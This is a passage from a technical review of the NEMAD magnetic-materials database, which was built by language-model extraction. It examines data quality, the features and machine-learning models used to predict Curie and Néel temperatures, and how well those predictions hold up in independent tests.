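Still, the gap between NEMAD and the older collections is too wide to be an accident of sampling. The interval for Court and Cole's 73% ends at about 79%, while NEMAD's begins at 94%. Part of the difference is probably real, because a language model given the whole article should be able to avoid some typical errors of the older programs. For example, Kelly and Cole found negative Curie temperatures in their data, which are impossible on the kelvin scale. These came from papers that gave a "paramagnetic Curie temperature", another name for the Curie–Weiss temperature,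 which can be negative. Kelly and Cole deleted these records, but positive Curie–Weiss temperatures would pass their filter. NEMAD has a separate field for the Curie–Weiss temperature, so its language model at least has a correct place to record it.

Leaving out difficult cases can also raise precision while lowering recall. When Gilligan and colleagues used only sentences that mention a single compound and a single temperature, their precision rose from 67% to 82%, but their recall fell from 31% to 20%. Without a recall figure for NEMAD, we cannot tell how much its 97% precision depends on leaving out difficult cases.

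The best test would be to run all the methods on the same articles. Gilligan and colleagues did this on a small scale, comparing their own workflow with ChemDataExtractor. Both had a precision of 67%, but they often found different temperatures, and their combined recall was 64%. None of these studies included NEMAD's workflow in such a test.

Each entry in MAGNDATA describes the full arrangement of a material's magnetic moments. Researchers usually determine this arrangement by neutron diffraction, in which neutrons scatter off the moments and reveal their pattern. MAGNDATA is therefore much more detailed than NEMAD, but also much smaller. It had 1,890 entries when Zhang and colleagues described it in early 2024 and 2,447 in October 2026.

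A hand-curated database doesn't always give a single correct answer for a material either. Sun and Peng found two or more entries for 464 of the 1,558 MAGNDATA materials whose entries give a plain chemical formula. Some of these entries describe the material under different conditions. Others are successive accounts of the same phase, sometimes published decades apart, and the database does not mark which is current. For example, researchers revised their description of uranium dioxide's magnetic order over several decades of experiments. Eight of the 18 materials that Sun and Peng studied closely were in MAGNDATA, and three of those eight had entries that disagreed.

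### What later users found in the data

Researchers who downloaded NEMAD had to clean it before they could use it, and they ended up with quite different amounts of data.

Burganova and colleagues cleaned the data most thoroughly. They stripped comments out of the composition field, averaged repeated measurements of the same compound, and then removed inconsistent records and compositions whose values conflicted. This left 3,942 compounds for predicting the Néel temperature and 2,378 for the Curie–Weiss temperature. Because the cleaning was stricter, the Néel set is about a quarter smaller than the 5,389 antiferromagnetic compounds that Itani and colleagues kept from an earlier, smaller version of the database. Burganova and colleagues do not report how many records they lost for each reason, and many of those records may have been correct but hard for a program to read.

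Teams that started from the same file ended up with datasets of different sizes. Ajaib and colleagues removed duplicates, ambiguous entries, and missing or non-numeric temperatures. The four groups in their analysis total 13,060 compounds, nearly 10% more than the 11,923 that Itani and colleagues used. Models described as trained on NEMAD may therefore have been trained on noticeably different data.

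Mahata and Priefer's cleaned data had Curie temperatures from 1.85 K to 1,394.15 K and coercivities from 0.01 to 90,000 oersteds. They checked how well repeated entries agree by comparing the highest and lowest Curie temperatures for each of the 164 compositions that had several records. The median difference was 42 K.

Mahata and Priefer's test sets included 1,686 records with 1,043 different compositions. The 164 repeated compositions, about a sixth of the total, must therefore account for nearly half of these records (about 800, or roughly five each).

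### Extraction errors and real differences

A gap of 42 K could mean that the language model misread a paper, or that two samples with the same formula really did lose their magnetic order at different temperatures. Mahata and Priefer list causes of both kinds, including differences between samples (processing, form and measurement conditions) and problems in the data (ambiguous formulas and transcription errors). They could not separate the two because their working file does not list the source paper for each record.

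The 200-record check gives an indirect way to separate extraction errors from differences between samples and measurements. If 3% of entries are wrong, the chance that a group of five contains at least one wrong entry is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. At the upper end of the interval, 6.4%, the chance is about 28%. Most of the repeated compositions should therefore contain no extraction error. Half of the groups have spreads above the median of 42 K, so a minority with errors can raise that median somewhat but cannot produce it. Unless the records with coercivities are much less accurate than the sample of 200, most of the 42 K spread must come from the samples and the measurements.

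That is physically plausible. The formula in a paper is often calculated from the ingredients, while the finished sample may have lost some oxygen or contain defects. Small particles can lose their magnetic order at a lower temperature than a large crystal. Measuring the Curie temperature also involves judgement, because the magnetization of a real sample fades gradually near it. One team may report the temperature where the magnetization falls most steeply, and another may extend the curve to zero.

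Extraction errors are more likely to appear as extreme outliers. Most of Mahata and Priefer's repeated compositions had fairly modest differences in coercivity, but a few spanned several powers of ten. Such a wide range could come from a mistaken unit, since one tesla corresponds to 10,000 oersteds, or from a real difference between a soft, carefully annealed alloy and a powder of the same composition. The only way to tell is to check the original papers.

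The best way to combine conflicting values depends on why they conflict. If three entries for one compound give 300 K, 310 K and 900 K, and the last is a misreading, the average is 503 K, which is wrong for every sample, while the median is 310 K. *Predicting the Curie Temperature of Magnetic Materials with Machine Learning* uses the median to reduce the effect of differences in synthesis and measurement. Burganova and colleagues averaged repeated values and dropped compositions whose values conflicted, which avoids the problem but loses data. If all three values are correct but belong to different crystal structures, none of these methods gives a meaningful answer.

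Removing outliers cannot correct an error that most of the entries share. Court and Cole had 920 records for bismuth ferrite, BiFeO₃. After removing outliers, they obtained a Néel temperature of 644 ± 9 K and a Curie temperature of 1,097 ± 32 K, both in line with accepted values. But bismuth ferrite is an antiferromagnet, and its Curie temperature is the temperature at which it loses its electrical polarization, not ferromagnetism. A program that sorted materials by whether they have a Curie temperature could count it as a ferromagnet that stays ferromagnetic above 1,000 K, and the close agreement among hundreds of records would make the mistake look more trustworthy.

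NEMAD contains some of the information that could explain the real differences, but cleaning tends to remove it. The comments that Burganova and colleagues deleted covered some of the main reasons two samples with the same formula behave differently, such as particle size. Without them, a model is given one formula with two temperatures. If these are 42 K apart, its best prediction is the midpoint, which is off by 21 K for each sample.

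## How is a transition temperature predicted from a chemical formula?

The main NEMAD models use only the chemical composition from each database entry as input. A program turns the formula into a fixed list of numbers, called features. The models fit patterns that connect these features with measured transition temperatures, and use those patterns to predict temperatures for new formulas.

### Turning a formula into numbers

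Itani and colleagues found 84 elements in their data, so the list begins with 84 numbers, one for each element's share of the atoms. If a compound has n_i atoms of element i and N atoms in total, the share is

p_i = n_i / N

FeCo₂Ge, one of the preprint's ferromagnetic candidates, has four atoms in its formula, so each element's share of the atoms is 0.25 for iron, 0.5 for cobalt, 0.25 for germanium and 0 for the other 81 elements.

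Next come averages of atomic properties, in which each element counts in proportion to its share. The average atomic number, for example, is

Z̄ = Σ p_i Z_i

where Z_i is the atomic number of element i. Iron has 26, cobalt 27 and germanium 32, so FeCo₂Ge has 0.25 × 26 + 0.5 × 27 + 0.25 × 32 = 28. The team calculated similar averages for atomic weight, magnetic moment, electronegativity (how strongly an atom attracts electrons in a bond), and the group and period, which are an element's column and row in the periodic table.

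Very different materials can share some of these averages. FeCo₂Ge has an average atomic number of 28, an average group of 10 and an average period of 4, the same as pure nickel. A model given only these three numbers would predict the same Curie temperature for both.

Two more features describe how evenly the atoms are spread over the elements, whichever elements they are. They are the L2 norm and the entropy:

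L2 = √(Σ p_i²)

S = −Σ p_i ln p_i

For FeCo₂Ge, the L2 norm is √(0.0625 + 0.25 + 0.0625), or about 0.61, and the entropy is about 1.04. Pure nickel has an L2 norm of 1 and an entropy of 0. A compound with equal parts of four elements has an L2 norm of 0.5 and an entropy of 1.39.

The last two features are the combined share of iron, cobalt and nickel, which is 0.75 for FeCo₂Ge, and the combined share of rare earths, which is 0.

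The features listed in the preprint comprise 94 numbers. The last ten can be calculated from the first 84 and a table of the elements, so they add no information about the compound itself, but they make it easier for a model to learn from few examples. For instance, the database may have only a handful of compounds with thulium, and the rare-earth share lets a model apply what it has learned from compounds of other, chemically similar rare earths.

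### Forests, boosting and neural networks

Itani and colleagues trained three types of model on these features. Two of them are made of decision trees, which are series of yes-or-no tests. A tree might first test whether iron, cobalt and nickel make up more than 40% of the atoms, then whether rare earths make up more than 10%, and so on, until only a small group of similar training compounds remains. The prediction is the average Curie temperature of that group. To build the tree, a program tries many tests at each step and keeps the one that best separates high temperatures from low ones.

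A single deep tree reproduces the quirks of its training data, including any misread temperatures. A random forest reduces this problem by averaging the predictions of many trees, 1,000 in this case. Each tree trains on its own random sample of the compounds, in which some compounds appear more than once and others not at all. At each step, the program also considers only nine or ten randomly chosen features out of 94. The trees therefore make somewhat different errors, which partly cancel in the average.

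Gradient boosting builds its trees one after another. Each new tree trains on the errors that remain after all the earlier ones, and the program adds a small part of its output to the running prediction:

new prediction = old prediction + 0.08 × (the new tree's estimate of the remaining error)

The factor of 0.08 is the learning rate that Itani and colleagues chose for XGBoost, a popular program for gradient boosting. Suppose a compound has a Curie temperature of 1,000 K and the starting prediction is 400 K. A tree that estimated the 600 K gap perfectly would raise the prediction to 448 K, and a second perfect tree would raise it to about 492 K. After 50 perfect trees, the gap would be about 9 K. Real trees do worse because each has to fit thousands of compounds. The small steps prevent any one tree from having too much influence. The team used 500 trees and trained each on a random 80% of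 the compounds and 60% of the features.

A neural network passes the features through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the prediction error. Itani and colleagues trained 30 eight-layer networks and averaged their predictions, which worked better than a single network.

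### Sorting compounds by magnetic type

To decide whether to predict a Curie or a Néel temperature for a new compound, the team trained a separate random forest of 500 trees to label each formula as ferromagnetic, antiferromagnetic or non-magnetic. The forest outputs the label that most of its trees predict.

NEMAD has no non-magnetic materials, which is why the team added the 11,389 non-magnetic compounds mentioned earlier. These came from the Materials Project and brought the total to 28,168. (On their poster, Itani and colleagues give 28,128.) They randomly assigned 60% of the compounds to training, 20% to validation, which they used to choose settings such as the number of trees, and 20% to a final test. The model gave the right label to 90% of the test compounds, but its performance varied by class:

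| Class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ferromagnetic | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Antiferromagnetic | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Non-magnetic | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Precision is the share of compounds given a label that belong to that class, and recall is the share of compounds in a class that were given the right label. The recall for antiferromagnets means that the model mislabelled about one in four of them. Antiferromagnets are the smallest class, so the model had fewer examples to learn from. They may also be harder to recognize from a formula, since the sign of the coupling between two magnetic moments can depend on the distance and angle between the atoms.

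The non-magnetic compounds make up 40% of the data and were the easiest to recognize, so they raise the overall accuracy. If antiferromagnets made up 35% of the magnetic test compounds, as they do in the whole database, the model labelled only about 85% of the magnetic compounds correctly (0.65 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.76).

Even the high score for non-magnetic compounds may be partly due to how the team combined the data. Many NEMAD formulas come from experiments in which researchers replaced a few percent of one element with another, while most Materials Project formulas have small whole-number ratios. A model could use an unusual fraction such as 0.04 as a sign that a compound came from NEMAD and is therefore magnetic. That would help on this test but not on a list of compounds that all come from the Materials Project.

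### Three ways to measure the error

Itani and colleagues scored the temperature models in three ways. If three magnets have measured Curie temperatures of 200, 400 and 900 K, and a model predicts 230, 380 and 800 K, the errors are 30, 20 and 100 K.

The mean absolute error (MAE) is their plain average, 50 K. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error:

RMSE = √[(30² + 20² + 100²) / 3] ≈ 61 K

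Squaring gives the large error more weight, so an RMSE well above the MAE is a sign that some predictions are far off.

The coefficient of determination, R², compares the model with one that always predicts the average of the measured values:

R² = 1 − Σ(y_j − ŷ_j)² / Σ(y_j − ȳ)²

where y_j is a measured temperature, ŷ_j the prediction for it and ȳ the average measured temperature. The average here is 500 K, so R² is 1 − 11,300/260,000, or about 0.96. A perfect model has an R² of 1, and one that always predicts the average has 0. Itani and colleagues give 0 as the lower limit, but R² is negative for any model that does worse than the average, as *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE* explains.

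R² depends on how widely the measured values vary as well as on the size of the errors. Stepurko and Laulainen (2026), in *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable*, express the connection as

RMSE ≈ σ √(1 − R²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured values. The same R² can therefore go with quite different errors in kelvin. This is important for NEMAD because its developers changed the spread of their data.

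### Balancing the data

When trained on all 11,923 ferromagnetic compounds, the three models underestimated the Curie temperatures of compounds with measured values above 500 K. To correct this, Itani and colleagues randomly removed 3,674 of the compounds with Curie temperatures below 300 K, leaving a "balanced" set of 8,249. The share of compounds below 300 K fell from 51% to about 29%, and the share above 600 K rose from 22% to about 32%.

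They then trained and tested each model on each dataset:

| Method | Dataset | R² | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | original | 0.80 | 70 K | 114 K |
| Random forest | balanced | 0.83 | 72 K | 113 K |
| XGBoost | original | 0.80 | 66 K | 114 K |
| XGBoost | balanced | 0.86 | 62 K | 105 K |
| 30 neural networks | original | 0.79 | 63 K | 118 K |
| 30 neural networks | balanced | 0.84 | 64 K | 110 K |

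On the balanced data, R² rose for all three models, but the average error fell only for XGBoost. The random forest's R² rose from 0.80 to 0.83, while its average error grew by 2 K. Itani and colleagues still concluded that all the models performed better on the balanced data.

This is possible because the test compounds changed along with the training compounds. Removing many of the low temperatures left the remaining values more spread out. The formula for σ gives a spread of about 255 K for XGBoost's original test set and 281 K for its balanced one. If XGBoost's RMSE had stayed at 114 K, R² would still have risen to about 0.84, so the wider spread alone could explain roughly two-thirds of the improvement from 0.80 to 0.86.

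The average errors are not directly comparable either. Compounds with low Curie temperatures may be easier to predict to within a given number of kelvins. If so, removing them makes the test harder, and the MAE could stay the same even if the model improved. A fair comparison would involve training one model on each dataset and testing both on the same compounds.

Balancing also pushes some predictions upward. Suppose 100 training compounds have nearly identical features, but 60 have a Curie temperature of 200 K and 40 have one of 700 K. The best single prediction for them is their average, 400 K. Balancing removed about 60% of the compounds below 300 K. If it removed 36 of these 60, the average of the rest would be about 513 K, above the 500 K threshold for candidates. Which prediction is better depends on whether the compounds that researchers later screen are more like the original mix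 or the balanced one.

The low predictions for magnets with high Curie temperatures are also less of a defect than they seem. Any model with incomplete information is most accurate overall when its predictions stay closer to the average than the true values do, so it tends to underestimate the highest temperatures. This doesn't mean that a compound with a predicted Curie temperature of 500 K will usually have a higher one.

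On the balanced set, XGBoost and the neural networks each predicted the transition temperature to within 50 K for 63% of the test compounds, compared with 55% for the random forest. Since the RMSE is far above the MAE for all three methods, a minority of the predictions must have been off by much more. The neural networks had an advantage over the random forest because they trained on 80% of the data rather than 60%.

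### Néel temperatures and the later scores

For antiferromagnets, Itani and colleagues used 5,389 compounds and did not balance the dataset. XGBoost performed best, with an R² of 0.85, an MAE of 32 K and an RMSE of 67 K. The neural networks had an R² of 0.82 and an MAE of 36 K, and the random forest had an R² of 0.76 and an MAE of 44 K.

These errors are about half as large as those for Curie temperatures, mostly because Néel temperatures vary less (their standard deviation in the test set works out to about 170 K). Predictions were less accurate for antiferromagnets with high Néel temperatures, which Itani and colleagues attribute to a lack of training examples.

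The abstract of the later version, with 67,573 entries, gives updated scores:

| Prediction | 2024 preprint, best model | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Curie temperature | R² 0.86, MAE 62 K | R² 0.87, MAE 56 K |
| Néel temperature | R² 0.85, MAE 32 K | R² 0.83, MAE 38 K |
| Magnetic type | 90% accuracy | 90% accuracy |

The database grew to two and a half times its former size, but the Curie score improved only slightly and the Néel score got worse. The new data may contain more unusual compounds or more errors, and the test compounds were probably different, so the models may have improved more than the scores indicate. If the new Curie score also comes from a balanced test set, it probably differs from the score on NEMAD's natural mix of compounds.

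### What the models rely on

For Curie temperatures, the most important features in all three models were the shares of iron, cobalt, all magnetic elements combined and rare earths, along with the average magnetic moment. The importance of iron and cobalt makes physical sense, since both have strong exchange coupling and high Curie temperatures. For Néel temperatures, the share of iron was the most important feature, and oxygen also ranked among the top features. Itani and colleagues took oxygen's importance as a sign that the models had captured superexchange, the coupling through oxygen that often makes oxides such as LaFeO₃ antiferromagnetic.

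A ranking of features doesn't show why a feature is useful, or whether it raises or lowers the predicted temperature. Oxygen, for example, could rank as important merely because it helps separate oxides from metals, two families with different typical transition temperatures.

Ajaib and colleagues used SHAP to see whether features raised or lowered a prediction. SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. In their model of NEMAD's Curie temperatures, a high average magnetic moment raised the prediction, while a mix of elements that differ widely in their f electrons generally lowered it. They warn that SHAP reflects correlations among the available features and may miss the deeper physics, especially in complex oxides.

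### One formula, several magnets

A formula gives the proportions of the atoms but not their arrangement, which can matter a lot. Iron germanide, FeGe, has three known crystal forms, but the formula gives all three the same features: half iron, half germanium, an average atomic number of 29 and so on.

In the hexagonal form, the iron moments are parallel within each layer but point in opposite directions from one layer to the next, which makes this form an antiferromagnet. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) report a Néel temperature of about 410 K in *Anisotropic transport properties and topological Hall effect in the annealed kagome antiferromagnet*.

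The cubic form of FeGe is close to a ferromagnet. Neighbouring moments are almost parallel, but their direction slowly turns through the crystal and completes a full circle over about 150 unit cells. Because the turn is so gradual, Tonacatl-Monez, Heid and De la Peña-Seaman treated this form as a ferromagnet in their calculations (*Correlation between magnetism and lattice dynamics for cubic FeGe under pressure*, 2025). Cevey, Wilhelm and colleagues measured an ordering temperature of 278.5 K (*Thermodynamic investigations in the precursor region of FeGe*, 2012).

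The third form is monoclinic, meaning its unit cell is slanted in one direction. Large crystals of it are antiferromagnetic, but Nie, Han and colleagues grew films about 35 nanometres thick on sapphire and found that they were ferromagnetic up to about 800 K (*Ferromagnetism and structural phase transition in monoclinic FeGe film*, 2024). They attribute the difference to compression of the crystal in the film.

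A model that uses only the formula must predict the same temperature for every form of FeGe. If its training data listed the cubic form at 278.5 K and the film at 800 K, the best compromise would be their average, about 539 K. FeGe would then pass the 500 K threshold, although the prediction would be off by about 260 K for both forms.

Ajaib and colleagues suspect that missing structural information also explains some of their weaker results. They trained separate models on the four chemical groups they had found in NEMAD. R² was 0.80 for compounds of iron, cobalt and rare earths, but only 0.58 for the oxides and 0.38 for the small carbon- and phosphorus-rich group. Magnetism in oxides depends on details such as crystal distortions, which their features describe poorly. But the average error was 100 K for the oxides and 87 K for the iron and cobalt group, so the difference in R² exaggerates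 the problem. Much of the gap in R² probably comes from the oxides' narrower range of Curie temperatures.

### Does adding the crystal structure help?

Itani and colleagues tried adding two structural features to the XGBoost model: the crystal system (a broad class such as cubic or hexagonal), coded as a number from 1 to 7, and the space group, coded as a number from 1 to 230. On the 5,176 ferromagnetic entries that had both, the model had an R² of 0.86, an MAE of 52 K and an RMSE of 89 K.

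Itani and colleagues describe this as a slight improvement on the formula-only model, which had an MAE of 62 K and an RMSE of 105 K. But R² was 0.86 for both models, so the errors shrank only about in proportion to the spread of the temperatures, which fell from roughly 281 K to 238 K. The lower errors could come entirely from the different selection of compounds. To find out, the team would have needed to train a formula-only model on the same 5,176 entries.

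These two features probably help little. Space-group numbers are labels, and close numbers can belong to quite different crystals, such as hexagonal FeGe (group 191) and cubic FeGe (group 198). Neither feature could separate the monoclinic film from the monoclinic bulk crystal, which differ in the exact distances between their atoms.

Schoener and colleagues used the full crystal structures they had matched to NEMAD entries. They represented each crystal as a graph, with a node for each atom and a link between neighbouring atoms that records their distance. A graph neural network repeatedly updates the numbers describing each atom using those of its neighbours, then averages them over all the atoms to make a prediction. The mean absolute error was 37.3 K for Curie temperatures and 22.6 K for Néel temperatures, compared with 56 K and 38 K in the NEMAD abstract. The network predicted the magnetic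 type with 95% accuracy, up from 90%.

These gains are much larger, but they don't isolate the effect of structure either. Schoener and colleagues could use only compounds with a matching structure in the ICSD, and these may be easier to predict than NEMAD's many mixed compositions. Their classification network also has two outputs, so it probably separated only ferromagnets from antiferromagnets, while the NEMAD model had a third class.

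Stepurko and Laulainen predicted several calculated properties of the same 154,875 Materials Project crystals, first from composition alone and then from the internal numbers of two neural networks that process the full structure. Using structure reduced the error by 6% to 9% for the size of the magnetic moment per unit of volume, and by 22% to 31% for the type of magnetic order. Composition thus seems to largely determine the strength of the moments, while structure has more influence on how they line up. Neither property is a transition temperature, so the benefit for Curie and Néel temperatures could be larger or smaller.

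## How well do the predictions hold up in independent tests?

NEMAD's developers tested their models on compounds picked at random from the same data that supplied the training compounds. A random split keeps the test compounds out of training, but not compounds very similar to them. If researchers measured a series of closely related alloys, most of the series ends up in the training data, and the model can predict the rest from those similar alloys. A high score on such a test doesn't show that the model can make accurate predictions for compounds unlike those it was trained on, which a search for new magnets requires.

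*Magnetocaloric Properties of Fe-Ni-Cr Nanoparticles for Active Cooling* has a good example of such a series, made by adding a little chromium to an iron-nickel alloy:

| Chromium (% of atoms) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie temperature (K) | 438 | 398 | 323 | 258 | 245 | 215 |

If the alloy with 3% chromium is in the test set and the other five are in the training set, a model can predict its Curie temperature closely without having learned anything about chromium in general. The average Curie temperature of its two neighbours in the series is 328 K, only 5 K from the measured value. If 80% of all compounds go into training, both neighbours will be included 64% of the time, and at least one of the other five alloys will be included almost always. If the whole series were missing from training, the model would have to infer from other alloys that the first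 1% of chromium lowers the Curie temperature by 40 K.

Citrine Informatics' *Model Validation via (LOCO) CV* (2026) traces the problem to how researchers work, since they often make many small changes to a few successful materials. Nelson and Sanvito (2019), in *Predicting the Curie temperature of ferromagnets using machine learning*, had already warned that almost any model would do well on a dataset full of close variants and then do badly on different compounds. To limit this, they measured the distance between two compositions as

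d = Σ |p_i − q_i|

where p_i and q_i are the shares of element i in the two compounds. If the distance was below 0.01, they kept only the compound with the simpler formula. This removes Co₅.₁Tb, which is 0.005 from Co₅Tb. But the closest alloys in the chromium series are 0.02 apart, so all six would stay.

In *Machine Learning Predictions of High-Curie-Temperature Materials* (2023), Belot, Taufour and colleagues showed how much a model can depend on data for similar materials. They predicted Curie temperatures along eight series of two-element alloys and compared them with measurements. Where there was a gap in the measurements, the predictions drifted towards 293 K, the average of the training data, instead of running smoothly across the gap. This made them too low for alloys with high Curie temperatures and too high for alloys with low ones.

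In the 2024 version of their work, Itani and colleagues used each composition only once, so the same formula should not appear in both the training and test data unless two papers wrote it differently. They don't describe any step for keeping a series of related compositions, such as the chromium alloys, together in either the training or the test data.

### Keeping repeated compositions together

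Mahata and Priefer measured the effect of exact repeats of a composition, using the 1,736 NEMAD records that had both a Curie temperature and a coercivity. They first split the records at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. They then made twenty grouped splits, each holding out a different set of compositions, so that all records of a composition were in either the training set or the test set. For each grouped split, they chose the best of nine combinations of features and tree-based models without looking at the test records.

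Because coercivity varies so widely, the models predicted its logarithm. An average error of 0.3 on this scale means that predictions are typically too high or too low by a factor of two. The table converts the coercivity errors into such factors:

| Test | Test records with a composition also in training | Curie R² | Curie MAE | Coercivity R² | Typical coercivity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
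| Random split, all features | 172 of 348 | 0.74 | 83 K | 0.67 | factor of 3.1 |
| Random split, composition only | 150 of 343 | 0.71 | 93 K | 0.65 | factor of 3.3 |
| Grouped split, average of 20 | none | 0.60 | 114 K | 0.59 | factor of 3.9 |
| Always predicting the training average | not applicable | not given | 231 K | not given | factor of 10.9 |

The first row includes labels for the kind of magnetic material, which nobody would have for a compound that hasn't been made, so the second and third rows are the better comparison. The average error for Curie temperatures is 21 K, or 22%, higher in the third row than in the second. The model is still twice as accurate as guessing the same temperature for every compound.

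The size of this drop is uncertain. Mahata and Priefer report only one random split of each kind, while R² for Curie temperatures ranged from 0.47 to 0.74 across the twenty grouped splits, the best of which scored higher than the random split. Another grouped split, which they used as a reference, gave only 0.33, partly because its test compounds happened to have similar Curie temperatures. So a single test on a dataset of this size can give a misleadingly high or low score.

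The 114 K error in Mahata and Priefer's test doesn't mean that NEMAD's own error of 56 K is really twice as large. Itani and colleagues trained on several times as many compounds and, at least in the preprint, had already merged repeated compositions. However, Mahata and Priefer's test is still fairly easy, because a grouped split can put the 1% and 5% chromium alloys in the training set and the 3% alloy in the test set.

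A stricter test would exclude whole chemical families from the training data. Meredig and colleagues, cited by Mahata and Priefer, did this in 2018 for predictions of the temperatures at which materials become superconducting. Their R² fell from 0.87 with random splits to 0.30. None of the groups that used NEMAD describes such a test for Curie temperatures.

Mahata and Priefer also calculated how far off a single prediction might be. For their final Curie-temperature model, they set a margin of 277 K on either side of the prediction, intended to contain 90% of measured values. Margins set in the same way in the twenty grouped tests contained 91% on average. With the 277 K margin, a compound would need a predicted Curie temperature of about 777 K for the whole range to lie above 500 K.

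They then applied the models to 20,000 computer-generated alloys of iron, cobalt, nickel, manganese, aluminium and silicon. Eleven had a predicted Curie temperature above 1,000 K and a predicted coercivity below 100 oersteds, but none met both limits once the margins were included. The alloys' median distance to the nearest training composition, measured with the formula above, was 0.358, compared with 0.063 for the compounds used to set the margins. The margins may therefore be too narrow for the compounds the screening was meant to find.

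### Why coercivity is hard to predict

In the grouped test, R² was almost the same for coercivity as for Curie temperature, which makes the coercivity model look better than it is. The measured coercivities span nearly seven powers of ten. A typical error of a factor of four is small compared with that range but very large for an engineer choosing a magnet.

A magnet's coercivity depends partly on its grain size and defects, which depend on how the sample was melted, milled, pressed and heated. The chemical formula doesn't include this information.

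The Curie temperature depends much less on such treatment. *Robustness of machine learning predictions for Fe-Co-Ni alloys* compares two alloys, each made in three ways. The first had Curie temperatures of 1,070, 1,088 and 1,108 K, and the second had Curie temperatures of 1,181, 1,199 and 1,205 K. Coercivity varied more with the method, and was lower in the samples with larger grains than in those made from ball-milled powder.

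When NEMAD has more than one record for the same composition, the Curie temperatures typically differ by 42 K. A prediction halfway between two such records misses each by about 21 K, a fifth of the average error in the grouped test. Coercivities typically differ by a factor of 4.2, so the best compromise between two records misses each by a factor of two, about half the average error on the logarithmic scale. This comparison is rough, but it suggests that better features could still improve the Curie predictions considerably, while much of the coercivity error will remain as long as the input is only a formula.

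Adding averages of atomic properties to the list of elements raised Mahata and Priefer's R² for Curie temperature from 0.60 to 0.63 but lowered it for coercivity from 0.59 to 0.57. The coercivity model relied most on the shares of samarium, neodymium, phosphorus and boron, and Mahata and Priefer conclude that it partly distinguishes chemical families. Samarium and neodymium are typical of rare-earth permanent magnets, while phosphorus and boron are common in glassy or very fine-grained alloys that are easy to demagnetize. A model can separate these families and still be unable to distinguish a well-made magnet from a poor one of the same composition.

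Narrower models can do better. Mahata and Priefer cite a model for iron-based alloys by Nachnani and colleagues, which included heat treatment among its inputs and reached an R² of 0.76 for coercivity. Another, by Milyutin and colleagues, reached 0.935 for alloys of iron, silicon and aluminium, but it used only 122 records, so its random test set had about 18.

### Tests on other collections and unfamiliar compounds

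Models can also be tested on data that other people collected. Ajaib and colleagues trained several models on the 2024 version of NEMAD. Extra Trees, a relative of the random forest that sets the thresholds in its yes-or-no tests at random, performed best. On NEMAD compounds, it had an R² of 0.87 and an average error of 51 K or 54 K (their table and text differ). On the roughly 2,500 ferromagnets that Nelson and Sanvito had compiled from handbooks and earlier databases, R² fell to about 0.71 and the average error rose to about 91 K.

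Ajaib and colleagues take this as evidence that the model generalizes, and it clearly does to some extent. But many of these compounds are well known and probably appear in NEMAD too. Ajaib and colleagues don't mention removing the overlap, so the error on compounds that were new to the model may have been larger than 91 K. Some of the error could also come from differences between the two collections, such as different measurements listed for the same alloy.

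Belot and colleagues used the same collection, but trained their model on two-thirds of it and tested on the rest. The average error was 69 K, so a model trained on about 1,700 hand-compiled compounds did better on this collection than one trained on thousands of NEMAD compounds. Part of the advantage probably comes from the random split, which usually leaves relatives of the test compounds in the training set. When Belot and colleagues applied their model to a second hand-compiled collection, its error rose to 90 K, even though 1,189 of the 3,194 compounds were also in the first collection.

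Belot and colleagues also tried the balancing step that Itani and colleagues later used, removing many compounds with low Curie temperatures. For compounds with Curie temperatures above 600 K, the average error rose by 14 K, to 141 K. Belot and colleagues concluded that the model needs the low-temperature compounds to predict the others accurately. This is evidence against the idea that balancing improved NEMAD's high-temperature predictions. However, their dataset was much smaller than NEMAD, so removing compounds might have done more harm.

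To predict Néel temperatures, Burganova and colleagues trained CatBoost, a gradient-boosting program, on the 3,942 NEMAD compounds left after their strict cleaning. With a random split, R² was 0.73 and the average error was 43 K, compared with 0.83 and 38 K for NEMAD's later version. A separate model for rare-earth oxides did best, with an R² of 0.83.

They then separated test compounds that resembled the training data from those that didn't. They measured how far each training compound was from its nearest neighbour in feature space, and counted a test compound as unfamiliar if its own distance was greater than 95% of these distances. The average error was 42.7 K for familiar compounds and 68.5 K for unfamiliar ones, and R² fell from 0.774 to 0.120. Only 4.3% of the test compounds were unfamiliar, a few dozen at most, so the R² of 0.120 is very uncertain. With so few of them in the test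 set, an ordinary random test gives almost no information about unfamiliar compounds.

In these three comparisons, the error grew by about 30% for Belot and colleagues, 60% for Burganova and colleagues, and at least 70% for Ajaib and colleagues. If NEMAD's published error of 56 K for Curie temperatures grew by similar amounts, it would be roughly 75 to 100 K for compounds outside the database. This range is only a guess because the tests differ in many ways, but it is probably closer than 56 K to the error a user should expect.

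The data may also contain patterns unrelated to magnetism. *Clever Materials* (Jablonka, 2026) found that models could often predict who had studied a material, in which journal and in what year, from its chemical description. Since some groups specialize in high-performing materials, a model could use these details as a shortcut to predicting performance. In one test, a model given only the predicted publication details classified whether solar-cell materials were in the top 10% with 90.0% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for a model that used the composition. However, answering "no" every time would also be right in 90% of cases. The shortcut was weaker under other measures and didn't work for battery capacity.

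Jablonka didn't test magnets, so it isn't known whether NEMAD has this problem. A team could easily check by keeping all entries from each paper on the same side of the split, because NEMAD records each source's DOI. Mahata and Priefer suggest such a test but could not run it because their file no longer included the sources.

### How much do wrong entries matter?

*Predicting the Curie Temperature of Magnetic Materials with Machine Learning* has the most direct evidence on data quality, though its first dataset came from the database that Court and Cole built automatically in 2018, not from NEMAD. After removing duplicates and unusable entries, Abedi Orang, Alaei and Oganov had about 3,700 compounds. Their CatBoost model reached an R² of only 0.66.

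When they looked for the reason, they found copper and dysprosium oxide (Dy₂O₃) listed as ferromagnets, along with compounds whose "Curie temperature" was really the temperature of an electrical transition or of the loss of antiferromagnetic order. They then compiled a second dataset of 2,504 compounds from several sources and checked the values by hand. With the same kind of features, R² rose to 0.87, and all eight methods they tried improved.

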